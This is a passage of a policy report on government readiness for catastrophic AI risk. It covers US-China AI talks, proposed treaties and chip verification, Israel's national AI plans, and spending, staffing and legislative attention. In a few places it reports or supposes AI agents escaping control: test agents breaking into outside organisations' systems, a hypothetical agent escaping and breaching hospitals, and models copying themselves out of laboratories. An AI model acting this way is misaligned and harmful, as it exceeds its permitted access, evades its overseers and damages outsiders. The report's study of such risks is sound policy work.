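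China's version is less precise about military use but more relevant to existential risk. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That would cover a model escaping from a laboratory, which a rule about military operations would not. Both versions are stated commitments, and neither requires American or Chinese companies to change what they do.

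Relations have since worsened. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. On 1 December, China accused Washington of "smearing" the Chinese business environment, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again later in December at the G20 summit in Miami. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

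### Proposals for binding limits

Campaigners and researchers have proposed much stricter agreements. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on "red lines" by the end of 2026. These are things that AI must never do or be used to do, such as copying itself without human approval or launching nuclear weapons. A month later, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and many others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

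A red line on behaviour is easy to explain, but often nobody can tell that a model is able to cross it until it has done so, whereas a limit on training applies earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a full draft treaty with such a limit, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's strictest rules begin, but leave existing models in use. Members would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into declared sites, where inspectors could check how they were used. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training and let members act against a violator, if necessary by disabling its facilities.

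No government of a leading AI country has backed a halt on superintelligence or a treaty like this one. The British human rights committee wants a national ban, but ministers have not adopted its proposal, and the prime minister's plan for the G20 is a principle about human control that sets no technical limit. Pope Francis, who was also a head of state, called in December 2023 for a binding treaty on the development and use of AI, though not for a halt. US Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence", but this is her personal position.

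Trump's position is unclear. He opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, but he said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that fear of losing control is no reason to slow development. But he would restrict systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals, according to the Russian site Sia.ru, citing the South China Morning Post. That exception could cover most of the campaigners' concerns, depending on who decides which systems qualify.

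Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reports. But governments can change course quickly after a shock, as Washington did over talks with China in 2026, so his forecast is more reliable over the next year than over the next decade.

### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

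The main practical objection to any treaty is that a country could cheat without anyone noticing. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but from outside a data centre, a forbidden training run looks like any other work. A country that cheated would gain an advantage over those that kept their word, and each side would suspect the other of cheating.

Supporters reply that inspectors could monitor the hardware instead. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. Very few companies can make the chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced ones. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, visit the sites that use them and compare the sites' electricity bills with the work they declare. Inspectors could miss some chips, as long as any project large enough to matter would be very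 hard to hide.

This is a good answer for chips not yet made, but a weaker one for the millions already in use. The United States has tried for years to keep its best chips away from Chinese developers, and is now investigating alleged smuggling connected with the former head of Nvidia's companion, Mint reports. Chinese companies have also rented advanced American chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to WPXI, so an inspector who found every chip would still have to establish who was using it. One advantage of a treaty over export controls is that China would help count the chips instead of trying to avoid the count.

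Members would also have to keep lowering any fixed limit as training became more efficient. To agree on each reduction, they would need to share what they knew about efficient training, which would help anyone trying to cheat.

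## Israel: plans for AI leadership and provision for catastrophic risk

Inspectors trying to count the world's AI chips would want Israel's help, because Israeli engineers design many of them. Michael Kagan, chief technology officer of the American chipmaker Nvidia, told a Tel Aviv conference in November 2026 that the company's chips are "either designed entirely in Israel or involve Israeli teams" (Wrobel, *Israel must build own AI infrastructure or risk dependence on foreign tech*). Israel also has a very strong cyber security industry. None of the leading frontier developers is Israeli, though Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, opened with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

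Israeli governments have produced at least four national AI plans since 2018, and a directorate in the prime minister's office has led the work since late 2025. The plans mainly aim to make Israel a leading AI power, and their published provisions include almost nothing about an AI system that nobody controls.

### Four plans and the money behind them

In 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked for a plan to put Israel among the top five countries in AI and other core technologies. Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania, who had earlier drawn up a similar plan for cyber security, led the work. Hundreds of experts volunteered for about two years, and the final report of September 2020 proposed spending 10 billion shekels, roughly $3 billion at the exchange rate of September 2025. The National Security Council had appointed the two men but never brought their recommendations to the government,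 according to *Artificial Intelligence – National Preparedness* (2024), a special report by the State Comptroller, Israel's official auditor.

A second committee, under the former government chief scientist Orna Berry, asked for half as much in December 2020. The government approved about NIS 1 billion in two phases, in August 2021 and February 2023, for what became the National AI Program. By the end of 2023 officials had signed contracts for only NIS 220 million of the first phase's NIS 550 million, and had used only NIS 30 million of the NIS 270 million meant for high-performance computing. The Defence Ministry's research directorate signed a contract for a Hebrew and Arabic language model on 31 December 2023, the last day of the phase.

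The Comptroller traced much of this to a lack of leadership. The innovation ministry was supposed to lead national AI policy, but after the change of government around the start of 2023 it worked only on particular issues. No other body had overall responsibility for a national plan, its budget or its progress.

Netanyahu then asked Yaakov Nagel, a close associate and reserve brigadier general, for advice on creating an AI unit in his office. Nagel's committee went well beyond that in August 2025, proposing to spend NIS 25 billion over five years, most of it on a state-owned supercomputer with about 60,000 processors. CTech's *60,000 GPUs and global talent* reported that the committee had offered no cost-benefit analysis and only a vague description of how the new unit should work.

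The government created the unit in September 2025 with NIS 120 million for 2025 and 2026, according to Xinhua's *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security* (2025). It is now called the National AI Directorate. On 12 October, Netanyahu appointed Erez Askal, a former commander of the army's geospatial intelligence unit, to lead it, The Jerusalem Post reported.

In May 2026 the government approved a preliminary work plan for the Directorate, described in JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*. In June it approved a national programme, which Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* summarised under eight headings: computing infrastructure, a quantum computer, foreign partnerships, training, changes in the labour market, a national institute, cyber and "physical" AI (AI in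 robots, vehicles and other machines), and public services. In August Netanyahu launched a more detailed five-year plan.

| Plan | Recommended or estimated cost | Money approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Israel and Matania, September 2020 | NIS 10 billion | None |
| Berry, December 2020 | NIS 5 billion | About NIS 1 billion, in two phases |
| Nagel, August 2025 | NIS 25 billion over five years | NIS 120 million for the new unit in 2025–2026 |
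| National AI Directorate, August 2026 | $2–5 billion a year | NIS 3 billion for the Directorate in 2026, or none of the yearly cost, depending on the source |

The business newspaper Globes puts the Directorate's 2026 budget at NIS 3 billion, about $900 million. In November, Wrobel reported that none of the $2–5 billion a year had been committed. Both could be right if the budget covers a single year and the government has promised nothing for later years. Some of the money is not new. Globes's Hebrew edition reported that the Finance Ministry had merged an earlier NIS 1.1 billion into the Directorate's budget for processors instead of adding to it, which left an increase of only about NIS 1 billion.

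The August plan had no itemised budget, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money, if any, would go to preventing a catastrophe. A senior industry source told Globes that what the Directorate presented was "too little and too late", but the source was referring to the task of advancing Israel's AI industry and getting ministries to adopt AI.

### What "existential", "safe" and "control" mean in the plans

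Israeli politicians usually use the word "existential" about the survival of the state. *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, an analysis from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, quotes the committee as writing that leadership in AI was "not a strategic option but an existential necessity". The committee linked this to Israel's long-standing security doctrine, under which a small country needs a qualitative edge over its enemies. This is a reason to build AI faster, whereas people who worry about human extinction usually want developers to slow down or take more care.

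The danger described in the INSS critique, subtitled "Rushing Toward the AI Abyss", is wasted money. The two researchers object that the committee pursued status symbols, such as a high place in international AI rankings, and that a government-run supercomputer would be inefficient.

The Comptroller's report has "preparedness" in its title, but mostly examines whether Israel was ready to compete in AI, looking at its budgets, researchers, computers and international standing. The auditors also found that the lack of approved AI regulation created risks, and urged that people remain "central to decision-making". They explained these concerns in terms of dignity, privacy, equality and transparency rather than catastrophic risk.

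In April 2026 the Israel Innovation Authority, which funds technology companies, published a draft strategy, *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI*. It calls AI both an opportunity and a "strategic risk", meaning the risk that Israel's position will erode.

The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions "safe AI" mainly in connection with public bodies' use of AI. Safe chatbots in ministries are worthwhile, but they do not address any of the dangers that Britain's AISI was set up to study. The summary lists Israel's main AI challenges as shortages of experts, computing power and accessible data, along with regulation, putting AI into practice, and getting ministries ready for change.

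The August 2026 plan is the most relevant to those dangers. According to Israel's National AI Directorate's *Israel Launches National AI Action Plan* (2026), it provides for new laboratories, developed with the National Cyber Directorate, to defend AI systems. This could prevent disasters, because a thief who stole the weights of a very capable model could remove its safeguards. But even a model perfectly protected from outsiders could still pursue something its developers did not intend.

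Askal often talks about national control. "If it's not your AI, you have no control over your country," he told the November conference, according to Wrobel. He worries that foreign companies or governments could cut Israel off from models it has come to depend on, and the American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June gave him a good example. He wants Israel to have its own model, computers and energy supply. A sovereign model would protect Israel from being cut off, but the Israeli government would then have to work out whether anyone can reliably control the model, a question it can now leave to foreign developers.

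He also expects energy, water and hospitals to run on AI within five to seven years. Stix and colleagues warn that this kind of dependence could turn an ordinary malfunction into a loss of control. Askal has called for trustworthy and secure systems with clear accountability, according to JNS's *Israel's national infrastructure will run on AI within a few years* (2026). Accountability mostly helps after something has gone wrong. Requiring every essential service to be able to run for a while without AI would do more. It would also serve Askal's own goal, because a foreign supplier would find it harder to blackmail Israel by threatening to switch its model off.

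### What officials have said about the danger

Netanyahu has described loss of control more plainly than most heads of government. In September 2023, about six weeks before the Bletchley summit, he told the UN General Assembly that AI could lead to wars on an unimaginable scale and that self-taught machines might come to control humans, which would be an even greater threat. He urged the leading nations to deal with these dangers quickly and together.

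The speech led to no visible programme on the subject. Hamas attacked Israel two weeks later, and the war that followed is probably part of the reason. When Netanyahu introduced the national programme in June 2026, he promised to turn Israel into "a global AI superpower, just as we did with cyber", Israel National News reported.

Ziv Katzir, who has since resigned as head of the National AI Program, expected huge benefits from AI but added that "we might see terrible things as well". He is quoted in ISRAEL21c's *AI is humanity's best hope and worst fear, says top AI policymaker*, which itself dismisses an apocalypse as unlikely.

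The Knesset, Israel's parliament, has a subcommittee on AI and advanced technologies. On 15 January 2025 it debated an urgent motion which claimed that Israel's position in AI was deteriorating compared with the rest of the world, according to the minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 9* (2025). Three members proposed the motion, including Orit Farkash-Hacohen, a former innovation minister who chaired the meeting. The motion concerned Israel's competitiveness, whereas the British human rights committee has demanded a ban on uncontrollable AI, though subcommittee members may have discussed such risks at other meetings.

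Israelis have heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction. In September 2026 the English-language site of Israel Hayom, a large Israeli newspaper, published *Inside the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity*. But none of the eight headings of the June programme assigns an office to watch for this danger. Askal's Directorate would be the obvious choice, since it coordinates AI policy across ministries and reports to the prime minister.

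### Private testing skills and no public institute

Neither the Directorate's summary of its plan nor the eight headings of the June programme includes a government body to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Israel was also not a founding member of the international network of testing institutes. The planned AI-security laboratories could develop into a similar testing body, because their staff would need to know how to attack AI systems in order to defend them. To do so, the laboratories would also need early access to foreign models and instructions to look for deception, self-replication and attempts to evade oversight.

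Irregular, a private Israeli-founded company formerly called Pattern Labs, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Its work is similar to some of AISI's, but it answers to its clients rather than to the Israeli public. A government could learn a lot by hiring such a company, much as AISI worked with SpecterOps on its Zero Energy test.

In August 2026 a Globes headline linked an Israeli start-up, apparently Irregular, to AI models that were getting out of control and breaking into websites. It appeared soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The headline does not show what part the company played or whether it did anything wrong. A testing company's responsibility would differ greatly depending on whether it designed the exercise, ran the computers it took place on, or only studied the results.

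The incidents showed that a test of a dangerous ability can itself hurt outsiders. If Israeli companies run such tests, the government has a reason to set conditions for them, such as live monitoring and no internet access without a specific need. AISI adopted such rules after its own failure in July. Israel could do the same without having a frontier developer or waiting for an international agreement. In the November remarks that Wrobel and JNS reported, Askal focused on dependence on foreign AI and did not mention the break-ins.

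Computing power may constrain a small testing team in Israel more than money would. Australia announced A$29.9 million when it created its institute, roughly 2% of the Directorate's reported budget for 2026. Globes puts the capacity of Israel's national supercomputer at about 4,000 leased processors, while OpenAI was using about 7,000 just to search its own records for agents that had got into other people's systems. An Israeli team would therefore do better to concentrate on a few kinds of test and share the results with Britain, which has offered its expertise to other governments.

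### Sector-by-sector rules

Israel has no general law on AI. *Government Resolution No. 212*, adopted in August 2021, made the innovation minister responsible for policy on AI regulation and ethics. The minister had to set up a working group to make recommendations within six months, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy*. The ministry published a draft policy in October 2022, and the minister adopted the final version in December 2023.

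*Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, leaves AI mostly to existing regulators, so a health regulator would deal with medical AI and a financial regulator with AI in banks. They are supposed to rely on current law and non-binding guidance. The challenges the policy describes include discrimination, privacy, safety, accountability and a lack of human oversight. According to *National strategies and programs for artificial intelligence*, by the Knesset's research staff, the government chose not to promote comprehensive legislation at that stage.

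The Comptroller found that the government as a whole had not approved this policy's principles by the end of the audit in 2024. IAPP's *Proactive caution* calls the document Israel's official AI policy because the minister endorsed it. According to INSS, two international rankings mistook it for a formally adopted national policy and raised Israel's score.

There is a good case for leaving ordinary harms to sector regulators. A bank supervisor understands lending better than a new AI agency would, and can judge whether a lending model discriminates. But this approach leaves a large gap for catastrophic risk, because a frontier model in training does not belong to any sector. If the model copied itself out of a laboratory, the hospital regulator would become responsible only when the model reached a hospital.

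Suppose the invented company in the earlier example lost control of its agent, and the agent broke into a hospital in Haifa as well as those in Lyon and Chicago. The Haifa hospital might have to report a data breach under privacy rules, but no Israeli AI law would require the developer to tell anyone in Israel what the agent was or how to stop it. Israeli officials might learn of the escape from authorities in Illinois or from the press.

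Israel's market is small, so a developer might stop selling there if the rules were expensive to follow. Incident reporting would add almost no cost, because a company that already had to prepare a report for New York within 72 hours could send a copy to Jerusalem. The government would need a law, an address that someone checks at all hours and a list of officials to call. *Military use, cyberattacks, political messaging* (Namer, 2026) describes Israel as favouring light regulation unless it sees an immediate danger to national security. A duty to report attacks by AI agents on Israeli systems should fall within that exception.

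### Powers over models and data centres

The Israeli government has no published power specifically to delay or withdraw a frontier model, and it could do little about one in California. It does have authority over computers in Israel, which will matter more if the national plan succeeds. Askal wants 100,000 advanced processors for domestic use and another 200,000 for technology companies and data centres. The plan also includes efforts to attract the world's leading AI laboratories to Israel.

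Officials could use these facilities to intervene, for example by requiring data centres to record who is using large numbers of processors and to shut down a customer's work on a lawful order. Writing such conditions into contracts now would be much easier than imposing them once the data centres are running.

The government may give up some of this advantage. Globes reported in August that officials were planning to build the state's new supercomputer abroad because they could build it faster there. Critics objected that Israel would depend on a foreign state for a critical resource. Israeli officials would also find it harder to switch off a model running in another country.

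### Emergency bodies with plenty of practice

Israel is better prepared than most countries for emergencies in general. The National Emergency Management Authority, part of the Defence Ministry, coordinates civilian readiness for wars and natural disasters, and the army's Home Front Command tells the public what to do. The National Cyber Directorate helps civilian organisations defend their networks. Years of war have given these bodies and the country's hospitals experience of working under pressure.

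Much of this experience would carry over to an AI emergency. Israel also has strong reasons of its own to keep the backup power and stored food that Gruetzemacher recommends. During the war that began in October 2023, the Knesset passed a temporary law that let security officials give binding instructions to hosting and digital-service companies facing severe cyberattacks. A permanent version that covered attacks without a human attacker would resemble the emergency power that some British MPs have proposed.

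The published AI programme gives these bodies no role in dealing with the danger. None of the eight headings from June gives the emergency authority a task or settles who would lead if an AI system were spreading by itself. According to The Jerusalem Post, Askal was to work alongside Yossi Karadi, the head of the National Cyber Directorate. The two could agree on a division of responsibilities fairly quickly, and may already have done so in private.

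### Agreements with other countries

Israel signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the Seoul ministerial statement in 2024, so it has formally accepted that AI could cause catastrophic harm and that systems might copy themselves without permission. It also signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI on the day it opened for signature. But, like the United States and Britain, it did not sign the Paris statement in February 2025. Zamir-Yaffe, in *Israel's AI dilemma*, suspected that Israel was following Washington rather than a strategy of its own. The Paris text contained almost nothing about extreme risk, so Israel's refusal to sign is weak evidence of how it views the danger.

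Israel's recent agreements mostly concern technology and access. In June 2026 Askal listed Israel's entry into Pax Silica, an American-led group on the supply of chips and other materials for AI, and a joint declaration with the United States on AI cooperation. He also mentioned agreements with Azerbaijan, India and Argentina. JNS's *Israel aims to lead next phase of AI revolution, PMO official says* quotes him as saying Israel had "entered the global AI club, which is increasingly closing its doors".

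Good relations with Washington could be very useful in an emergency, since the main frontier developers are American. But friendship does not guarantee a warning, as Australia learned when OpenAI took 84 days to report the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Israel could ask American officials to promise to pass on reports of escaped or misbehaving systems that might reach Israeli networks.

Stricter international rules would conflict with Israel's plans. Under the draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a serious national language model would probably exceed the training limit, and Israel would have to declare its planned processors. A government that considers AI leadership necessary for the country's survival would find such a treaty hard to accept unless its enemies were bound too. Israel has also always declined to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation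 Treaty, so inspections would be sensitive even without AI.

### Israelis who want the government to do more

The best-known Israeli critics of the government's AI policy mostly want Israel to compete harder. In January 2025, INSS (2025) called for a new national strategy because of Israel's decline in AI and recommended a supercomputer with at least 40,000 processors. Zamir-Yaffe, who heads AI work at the think tank RISE Israel, wants a strategy covering chips, cyber security, infrastructure, skills and regulation. These proposals would give Israel more expertise, which a testing institute would also need, but they are not designed to prevent a loss of control.

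A smaller group in Israel is concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, and the government could seek its advice without going abroad. The historian Yuval Noah Harari of the Hebrew University signed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe. David Manheim leads the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, a small Israeli nonprofit that works on risks to humanity's future. Amit Ashkenazi contributed to the International AI Safety Report on behalf of a Tel Aviv University centre for digital law, according to Shamgar Center's *The 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026).

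One ambition in the August plan could bring the two groups together. Someone speaking for the plan told Il Sole 24 Ore that Israel intended to write the first global standard for certifying AI that makes probabilistic decisions in the physical world. The standard would largely concern product safety, such as whether a robot hits somebody, but it could also require the human-held keys that Gruetzemacher proposes for robots.

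### What secrecy and size can explain

The evidence is weakest on defence. The National Program expressly excludes defence preparations for AI, which other bodies handle. Israel's army and intelligence services use AI extensively, and their cyber units have good reason to study AI agents as attackers. They may have examined loss of control without disclosing it.

A journalist writing about NIS 25 billion might have left out a paragraph on superintelligence in the Nagel report or the August plan, so the lack of any mention in the press is only moderate evidence that the documents don't discuss it. Journalists would be much less likely to overlook a testing institute, a reporting law or a budget for catastrophic AI risk.

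Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the lack of an emergency plan, because cloud companies, hospitals and power stations would have to carry out most of it and would need to know about it to rehearse. Some details should stay secret, particularly from an AI system that might read them, but the name of the office in charge doesn't need to be.

Israel's size explains more. It cannot examine a foreign company's weights as the European Commission can, or restrict an American model's customers as Washington did. It has no frontier laboratories, so it would be unfair to fault it for not regulating them. But several useful measures don't require a frontier laboratory, including a duty to report incidents, conditions for data centres, rules for testing companies and an office in charge of AI emergencies.

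| Function | What Israel has | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Netanyahu's 2023 speech to the UN; no office publicly responsible for the danger | Stated |
| Test | Planned laboratories for defending AI systems against attack | Stated |
| Legislate | A non-binding policy that leaves AI to sector regulators | Stated |
| Intervene | No published power specific to frontier models | None |
| Respond | Experienced emergency and cyber bodies, with no published role in an AI emergency | Actually used, but for other emergencies |
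| Coordinate | The Bletchley and Seoul texts, a signed but not necessarily binding treaty, and AI agreements with the US and others | Stated |

### After the election

Israeli law required an election by 27 October 2026, and Globes had warned in August that the Directorate might not survive it in the same form. Netanyahu's party, Likud, had already chosen Oren Dobronsky to take charge of AI if it formed the next government. Dobronsky was a technology entrepreneur and investor known for a television programme about start-ups. His background suggests that the party saw AI mainly as a matter for business and technology.

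The Directorate was still working under Askal on 9 November, when he gave his Tel Aviv speech about sovereignty. It also launched its national institute for applying AI to public problems, which plans to take on 10 to 14 projects a year. According to JNS, the challenges Askal cited included fourth-grade mathematics, traffic on a toll road, and the first meeting between a doctor and a patient.

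## How much attention governments have paid: money, staff, legislators and rankings

A national AI institute can reasonably work on maths lessons and toll-road traffic, but that work also fits a common complaint that governments think a great deal about AI and hardly at all about the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, said in December 2025 that "most lawmakers still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers" (California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*). Miotti wants governments to ban superintelligence, so he has a motive to describe them as unaware. He is also in a good position to know, because his staff have briefed legislators in several countries.

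Miotti was talking about what legislators know. A government can also be inattentive by spending very little on the danger, employing few people to work on it, or having leaders who don't believe in it. It can be inattentive in one way but not another. Britain, for example, built the world's best-known testing institute while most of its members of Parliament had taken no public position on superintelligence.

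### Money

Canada provides the clearest comparison because one announcement covered spending on both AI safety and AI more broadly. In April 2024, its government promised C$2.4 billion for AI. About 2% of this, C$50 million, was for a new safety institute, while C$2 billion, 40 times as much, was for computing power.

The other comparisons mix years and kinds of money, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude. The figures for private investment come from Stanford University's AI Index.

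| Country | Testing and safety | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50m for the safety institute, 2024 | C$2.35bn for the rest of the same package | 1 to 47 |
| Britain | £66m a year for AISI, mid-2026 | About £500m a year for the AI Opportunities Action Plan (£2bn in the 2025 Spending Review, if spread over four years) | 1 to 8 |
| Britain | The same £66m, or about $86m at $1.30 to the pound | $4.5bn of private AI investment, 2024 | 1 to 52 |
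| United States | Up to $10m for the federal testing centre, fiscal year 2024 | $109.1bn of private AI investment, 2024 | 1 to 10,900 |
| Israel | No published budget | NIS 3bn reported for the National AI Directorate, 2026 | None possible |

Britain clearly differs from the others. Its ratio may have improved since, because an unstated part of the £500 million in the November 2026 Budget will go to testing.

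A lopsided ratio doesn't prove neglect, because governments don't decide how much private investors put into AI, and computers for training AI are extremely expensive while testing is fairly cheap. A typical run in AISI's hardest cyber test cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The American ratio is still hard to defend, since $10 million would pay for perhaps a few dozen specialists to examine the products of an industry that attracted that much private money about every 50 minutes.

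Most governments could not work out such a ratio. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), in which the national audit offices of 12 countries compared their findings, reported that only 5 of the 11 governments that answered had a clearly defined AI budget. The other six spread the money across budgets for digital services, innovation and individual ministries. Where governments broke down their AI spending, computing often took the largest share (49% in one case), while regulation and governance were among the smaller items. These would mostly cover ordinary harms such as privacy breaches, so the share for catastrophic risk is presumably even smaller.

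### Staff and ministers' time

AISI has just over 100 technical staff, about a tenth of the number of AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The European Commission's AI Office had 40 safety staff earlier in 2026 and has been adding more. Both teams are small, but no government had such a team a few years ago.

Ministers' and officials' private beliefs are much harder to establish, but their diaries give some idea of whom they listen to. The most detailed count for Britain is in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. lgonza and a co-author belong to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. They used official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, which anyone can check.

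Ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI in that time. The science department held 314 of them, or about five a week. Industry outnumbered everyone else there by 8.7 to 1, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had more meetings (37) than all the non-industry groups combined (28). ControlAI had about one meeting with any minister.

British ministers were therefore hearing about AI, but almost entirely from companies that make or sell it. Some of those companies warn about catastrophe themselves and may have raised it with ministers. The public record doesn't settle this, because it gives only a brief purpose for each meeting. But a company is unlikely to use a meeting with a minister to argue for a ban on its main product.

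In Israel, the cabinet's record on cyber security is indirect evidence of how much attention it has paid to AI risk. Ynetnews' *Government indifference, exposed databases* reports the State Comptroller's finding that from a decade before the October 2023 war until mid-2025, prime ministers held only one Security Cabinet discussion devoted to cyber threats, in 2018. No national cyber drill took place in the six years before the war. The first tabletop exercise took place in November 2024, and no politician took part.

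The "indifference" in that headline was to cyberattacks, not AI. But Israel has a cyber directorate, a large cyber industry and enemies who constantly attack its networks. If its most senior ministers held only one meeting dedicated to that danger in over ten years, they probably spent less time on the risk of losing control of AI, unless they discussed it in meetings the auditors didn't count. The finding also qualifies the favourable picture of Israel's emergency bodies. They have plenty of practice, but they had done little practice for cyberattacks with the politicians who would have to give the orders.

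### Legislators who have taken a position

Legislators talk about AI more than they used to. Stanford's AI Index counted mentions of it in the legislative records of 75 countries and found that they rose about 21% in 2024 and have increased roughly ninefold since 2016. The count doesn't distinguish a question about chatbots in schools from a speech on extinction, so it is very little help in measuring attention to existential risk.

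Signatures are a better measure, because each one commits a named politician to a text. ControlAI has collected most of them.

| Date | Signatories or sponsors | Number | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures | Over 100 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| 5 May 2026 | The same | 125, of whom 93 sit at Westminster | The same |
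| 11 September 2026 | MPs and peers | Over 70 | A British ban on superintelligence and an international agreement |
| 23–24 September 2026 | Members of the US Congress | At least 3 | A ban, and a pause on advanced AI |

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, the statement behind the first two rows, asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised, which is milder than a ban. It reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, but its own claim is that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". A peer could therefore sign it without personally thinking extinction likely.

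lgonza puts the signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That figure seems to divide all 125 of them by the membership of Westminster alone, although 32 sit in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. Counting only the 93 gives between 6% and 7%. That is still fast growth from nothing in 16 months, with about three staff working on it. Just under half of the uncommitted politicians who met ControlAI went on to sign, but those willing to take the meeting were probably more sympathetic than their colleagues.

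The post compares the campaign with eight others, mostly to argue that ControlAI deserves more funding. One comparison also suggests that the idea needs much more support in Parliament. 412 MPs signed up to Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law before Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI had around 45 MPs in May 2026, although they were signing a more demanding text about a much less familiar problem.

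In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months. Those briefed didn't necessarily endorse ControlAI's views, but somebody in roughly one congressional office in six had heard about superintelligence from this small group, which makes Miotti's complaint harder to sustain for 2026 than for 2025.

### Two bills to ban superintelligence

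The September letter, which ControlAI published, had more prominent signatories than the earlier statement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The signatories asked Andy Burnham to support a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced three days earlier. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

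Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted the bill. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, get round or displace the human authorities. This definition directly addresses loss of control, but nobody could be sure that a system met it until the system existed. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources and inputs from which someone might build a superintelligence. In practice, nearly all of the bill's force would depend on how ministers defined precursors.

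*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human abilities is a much lower bar than far exceeding them, so a prosecutor could argue that a model had crossed it long before most researchers would call that model superintelligent.

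The American bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department was running and had written safety rules. Its threshold is 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's, but the bill would use it to stop training, while the EU uses it to decide who must file documents. Anyone who recklessly broke the main provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

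Neither bill is likely to become law in this form. Sobel's has no government support and was not due for its second reading until 13 November. In Washington both versions went to committee, and Sanders plans to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. When he introduced it, six weeks before the midterm elections, he apparently thought most candidates weren't discussing the issue, complaining that they "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

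This activity is easy to overcount because three of Parliament's most prominent initiatives on the subject involved the same MP, Sobel, and one campaign group helped with at least two of them. Sobel introduced the bill, drafted the March 2026 amendment on emergency shutdown powers with ControlAI's help, and chairs the human rights committee that recommended a ban. He is not alone, since the amendment had 11 co-sponsors from three parties and the committee is cross-party. The government has since rejected the "kill switch" that the amendment proposed, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

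### Whether voters are ahead of their governments

Polls suggest that Americans want more AI regulation than they are getting. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center, which has no stake in the argument, asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would regulate AI too little or too much. 58% said too little and 21% said too much. But the question covered AI in general, so many respondents may have been thinking about jobs or privacy rather than existential risk.

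The Future of Life Institute asked about 2,000 American adults a more relevant question in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never exist, while 5% wanted it as fast as possible. The institute organised that October's public statement against superintelligence, so it wanted this result, and few people will tell a pollster that they favour building something before it is safe. But the gap is so wide that fairer wording probably wouldn't reverse it.

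Sanders cites more dramatic figures, saying that 91% of Americans want safeguards on AI and 73% fear it may threaten humanity's survival. The Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV repeats them from his Atlantic column without naming a pollster, date or sample, so they add little evidence.

Pew surveyed people in 25 countries, including Israel, about AI in spring 2025. Its main question was whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. People concerned about rude chatbots would give the same answer as people concerned about extinction, so the survey isn't enough to tell whether Israel's government is less concerned about existential risk than its voters are.

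In the United States it probably does, at least on binding rules. That may not matter much to politicians, because people can agree with a pollster that AI needs strict limits and then vote based on prices or immigration.

### What the readiness rankings measure

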